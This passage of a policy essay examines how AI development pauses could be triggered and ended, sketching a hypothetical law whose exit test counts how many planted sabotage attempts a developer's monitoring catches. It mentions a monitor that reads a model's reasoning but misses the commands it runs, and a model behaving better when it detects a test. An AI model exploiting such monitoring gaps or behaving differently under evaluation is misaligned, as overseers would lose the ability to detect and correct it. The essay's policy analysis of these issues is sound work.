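The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. That is plausible for a pause of one stage of work at one company, since smaller experiments continue and rivals do not stop. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Amodei's stated purpose was to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive does not measure either. But a pause meant to give the whole field more time would have to cover more companies and more stages of work.

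Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay too small to matter, or welcomed the prospect of rules that would bind competitors.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, so a pause law would start with unusual support from the companies it would restrain. Developers may turn against it later, as the biologists behind the recombinant DNA halt did. In the political commentary *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei, worries that a company that races to the front to set a good example also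 makes everyone else race. Banks, hospitals and software firms that would be harmed by AI attacks might be more reliable supporters of a pause than developers, as the GPS manufacturers were reliable opponents of LightSquared.

### What would end it

The pauses of 2026 show different ways a pause can end. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The company sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned. Pachocki's limits would rise when monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. This is the best of the three designs, but The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name nobody outside the companies to confirm that the milestone has been reached.

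The condition for ending a pause should address what caused it. If a model stole data by getting around the limits on its internet access, the developer would have to show that it had found the cause and that the new limits hold when someone attacks them. If a model showed a dangerous ability in testing, the ability itself would be the cause, so the developer would have to show that it can control a model with that ability, for instance by detecting nearly all of the model's attempts to sabotage its work. Security against theft of the model would need a separate test, because a thief could run it without the developer's monitoring.

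Neither the developer nor the official who imposed the pause should decide alone whether it has ended. Embedded evaluators could report the result, and a small public board could confirm it by a deadline. The board should not wait for a permanent policy on AI before acting, because a similar wait held up gain-of-function researchers from 2014 until 2017. It would also need a rule for what happens if nobody passes. Keeping the pause in force by default protects the public, but the annual clause against embryo editing shows that officials can renew a stop for a decade without examining whether the danger has changed. A public vote every six months, with the evidence published, would at least make officials reexamine the danger.

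### A hypothetical pause

Suppose Congress required anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power to admit authorised evaluators. A pause would begin if the model reached a published score on tests of hacking or automated AI research, or if it caused a serious incident. The pause would end once evaluators had the model attempt 200 acts of sabotage, hidden among its ordinary work, and the developer's monitoring missed no more than four. A monitor that misses one act in twenty on average would pass by luck less than 3 percent of the time. The test's figures are invented, but a law would need figures of this kind.

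If a model passes the threshold score for hacking partway through reinforcement learning, the LightSquared tests support pausing immediately, because engineers measured the interference before any tower went into service. The FCC began those tests without a standard for harm, which shows why the law must set the score beforehand. A vaguer trigger, such as any model that might be dangerous, could cover too much, as the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function grants did when it included tuberculosis studies that NIH's own staff considered safe.

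The pause begins automatically that day. The company may study the model but may not make it more capable, use it to build other models or sell it. American drug law has likewise barred companies since 1962 from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. Merrell got thalidomide to patients without approval by handing out the tablets as a clinical trial, and an AI company could use a similar loophole by giving its model to hundreds of "trusted partners" and calling it testing. The pause law therefore limits how many organisations may use a paused model and requires the company to keep a list of them.

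A company might think the score that triggered a pause was a fluke. The regulator would have to publish its reasons within a week, and the company could ask a court to review them. This follows the example of the EPA, which won the leaded gasoline case after publishing its evidence and inviting comments. The process should avoid repeating what happened with Libra, when Facebook and its partners never received an order they could challenge or a list of what to fix.

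In the fifth week evaluators run the sabotage test, and the monitoring misses 31 of the 200 attempts. Engineers discover that the monitoring reads the model's written reasoning but often overlooks the commands the model runs. They can fix this because the law lets safety research on the paused model continue. The scientists who met at Asilomar likewise thought of safer host bacteria while their experiments were on hold. But containment rules and a lawsuit delayed NIH virologists who wanted to test whether modified bacteria could infect mice, so the law explicitly exempts safety research.

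Meanwhile a second American company reaches the same score and has to stop too. A Chinese company then releases a model almost as good. The law keeps it out of the American market until it passes the tests, as the supersonic ban kept foreign airliners from flying over the country at full speed, but customers elsewhere can still buy it. The paused companies complain that they have to wait while a competitor continues, as scientists who depended on American money had to in 2013 when their colleague Ron Fouchier restarted his bird flu research.

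In the fourteenth week the monitoring misses only three attempts. The board has 30 days to confirm the result, and if it does nothing the pause ends, after about eighteen weeks in total. Frances Kelsey's sixty-day clock is a warning against letting silence count as approval, but the 1938 law approved drugs that nobody had shown to be safe, while here the developer has already passed the test. Evaluators stay at the company afterwards, and the next model has to pass a stricter version of the test. With recombinant DNA the rules moved in the opposite direction, as NIH relaxed its containment requirements when evidence of safety accumulated. But each new AI model is more capable than the one before, so evidence about an old model is weaker support for relaxing the rules on a new one.

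### Rivals would continue

The usual objection to any pause is that China would catch up. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an eighteen-week pause would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. A country could still decide that a pause is worth the loss. Amodei argues that the United States can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that it has room to take reasonable precautions.

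One country can impose a short pause at a high threshold on its own, but at least for now it can't impose a long one. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. A pause that long by American companies alone would outlast their whole lead, so it would need either China's agreement or much tighter control over chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a worldwide register of chips, and hardware that blocks very large training jobs, but they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use.

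### Open models cannot be recalled

The EU's power to recall a model would have little effect once thousands of people had copied its weights. A pause can therefore affect an open model only before publication, which is an argument for applying the trigger during training.

This reply works only for developers the law can reach. The best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. A pause triggered by an American closed model would not prevent an open model with the same abilities from appearing later, but it would give everyone warning. Software companies could use those months to repair the flaws that such a model would find. The warning may be long enough for some dangers but not others, since a government can prepare for new hacking tools much faster than for a new biological weapon.

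### The tests would miss the danger

Capability tests cover only the dangers that people have thought of, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the main trigger for a pause. A capable model might also behave better when it detects a test. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the problem with tests is practical as well as theoretical.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty and respond by continuing to monitor drugs after approval, as Australia did with lumiracoxib. The equivalent for AI is the incident trigger, backed by evaluators who can see what happens inside the company. This safeguard is weaker for AI, because a drug harms patients one at a time, while a single AI failure could do most of its damage at once. The better response is to set the thresholds low enough to leave a margin for dangers the tests miss. That makes false alarms more likely, and officials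 would have to accept some of them. The possibility that tests miss dangers is a reason for more caution about models that pass, and only rarely a reason to allow a model that fails.

### Officials would abuse the power

Someone who can stop an AI company can also punish it for its politics. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and threatens protected speech. Some people saw the June order, for example, as retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

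Anthropic's proposal would limit the power to block models to the four risks it names, and add protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The GENIUS Act is a useful example because it lists the findings officials must make before deciding on a stablecoin. A pause law could similarly require officials to apply the same test to every company, publish the results and allow a quick appeal. If two models reached the same score, the regulator would have to stop both or explain in court why it treated them differently. In June, officials were able to act against Fable 5 and leave GPT-5.5 on sale without having to explain the difference in court.

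These limits would not help if officials could bypass them. An administration that disliked a company could still send it an export control letter, or call its partners, as regulators did with Libra. Congress would have to state in the statute that the new procedure is the only lawful way to halt a model on safety grounds. The White House would then lose a power it has already used and gain a slower, more public one, so it may resist the safeguards more than the pause itself.
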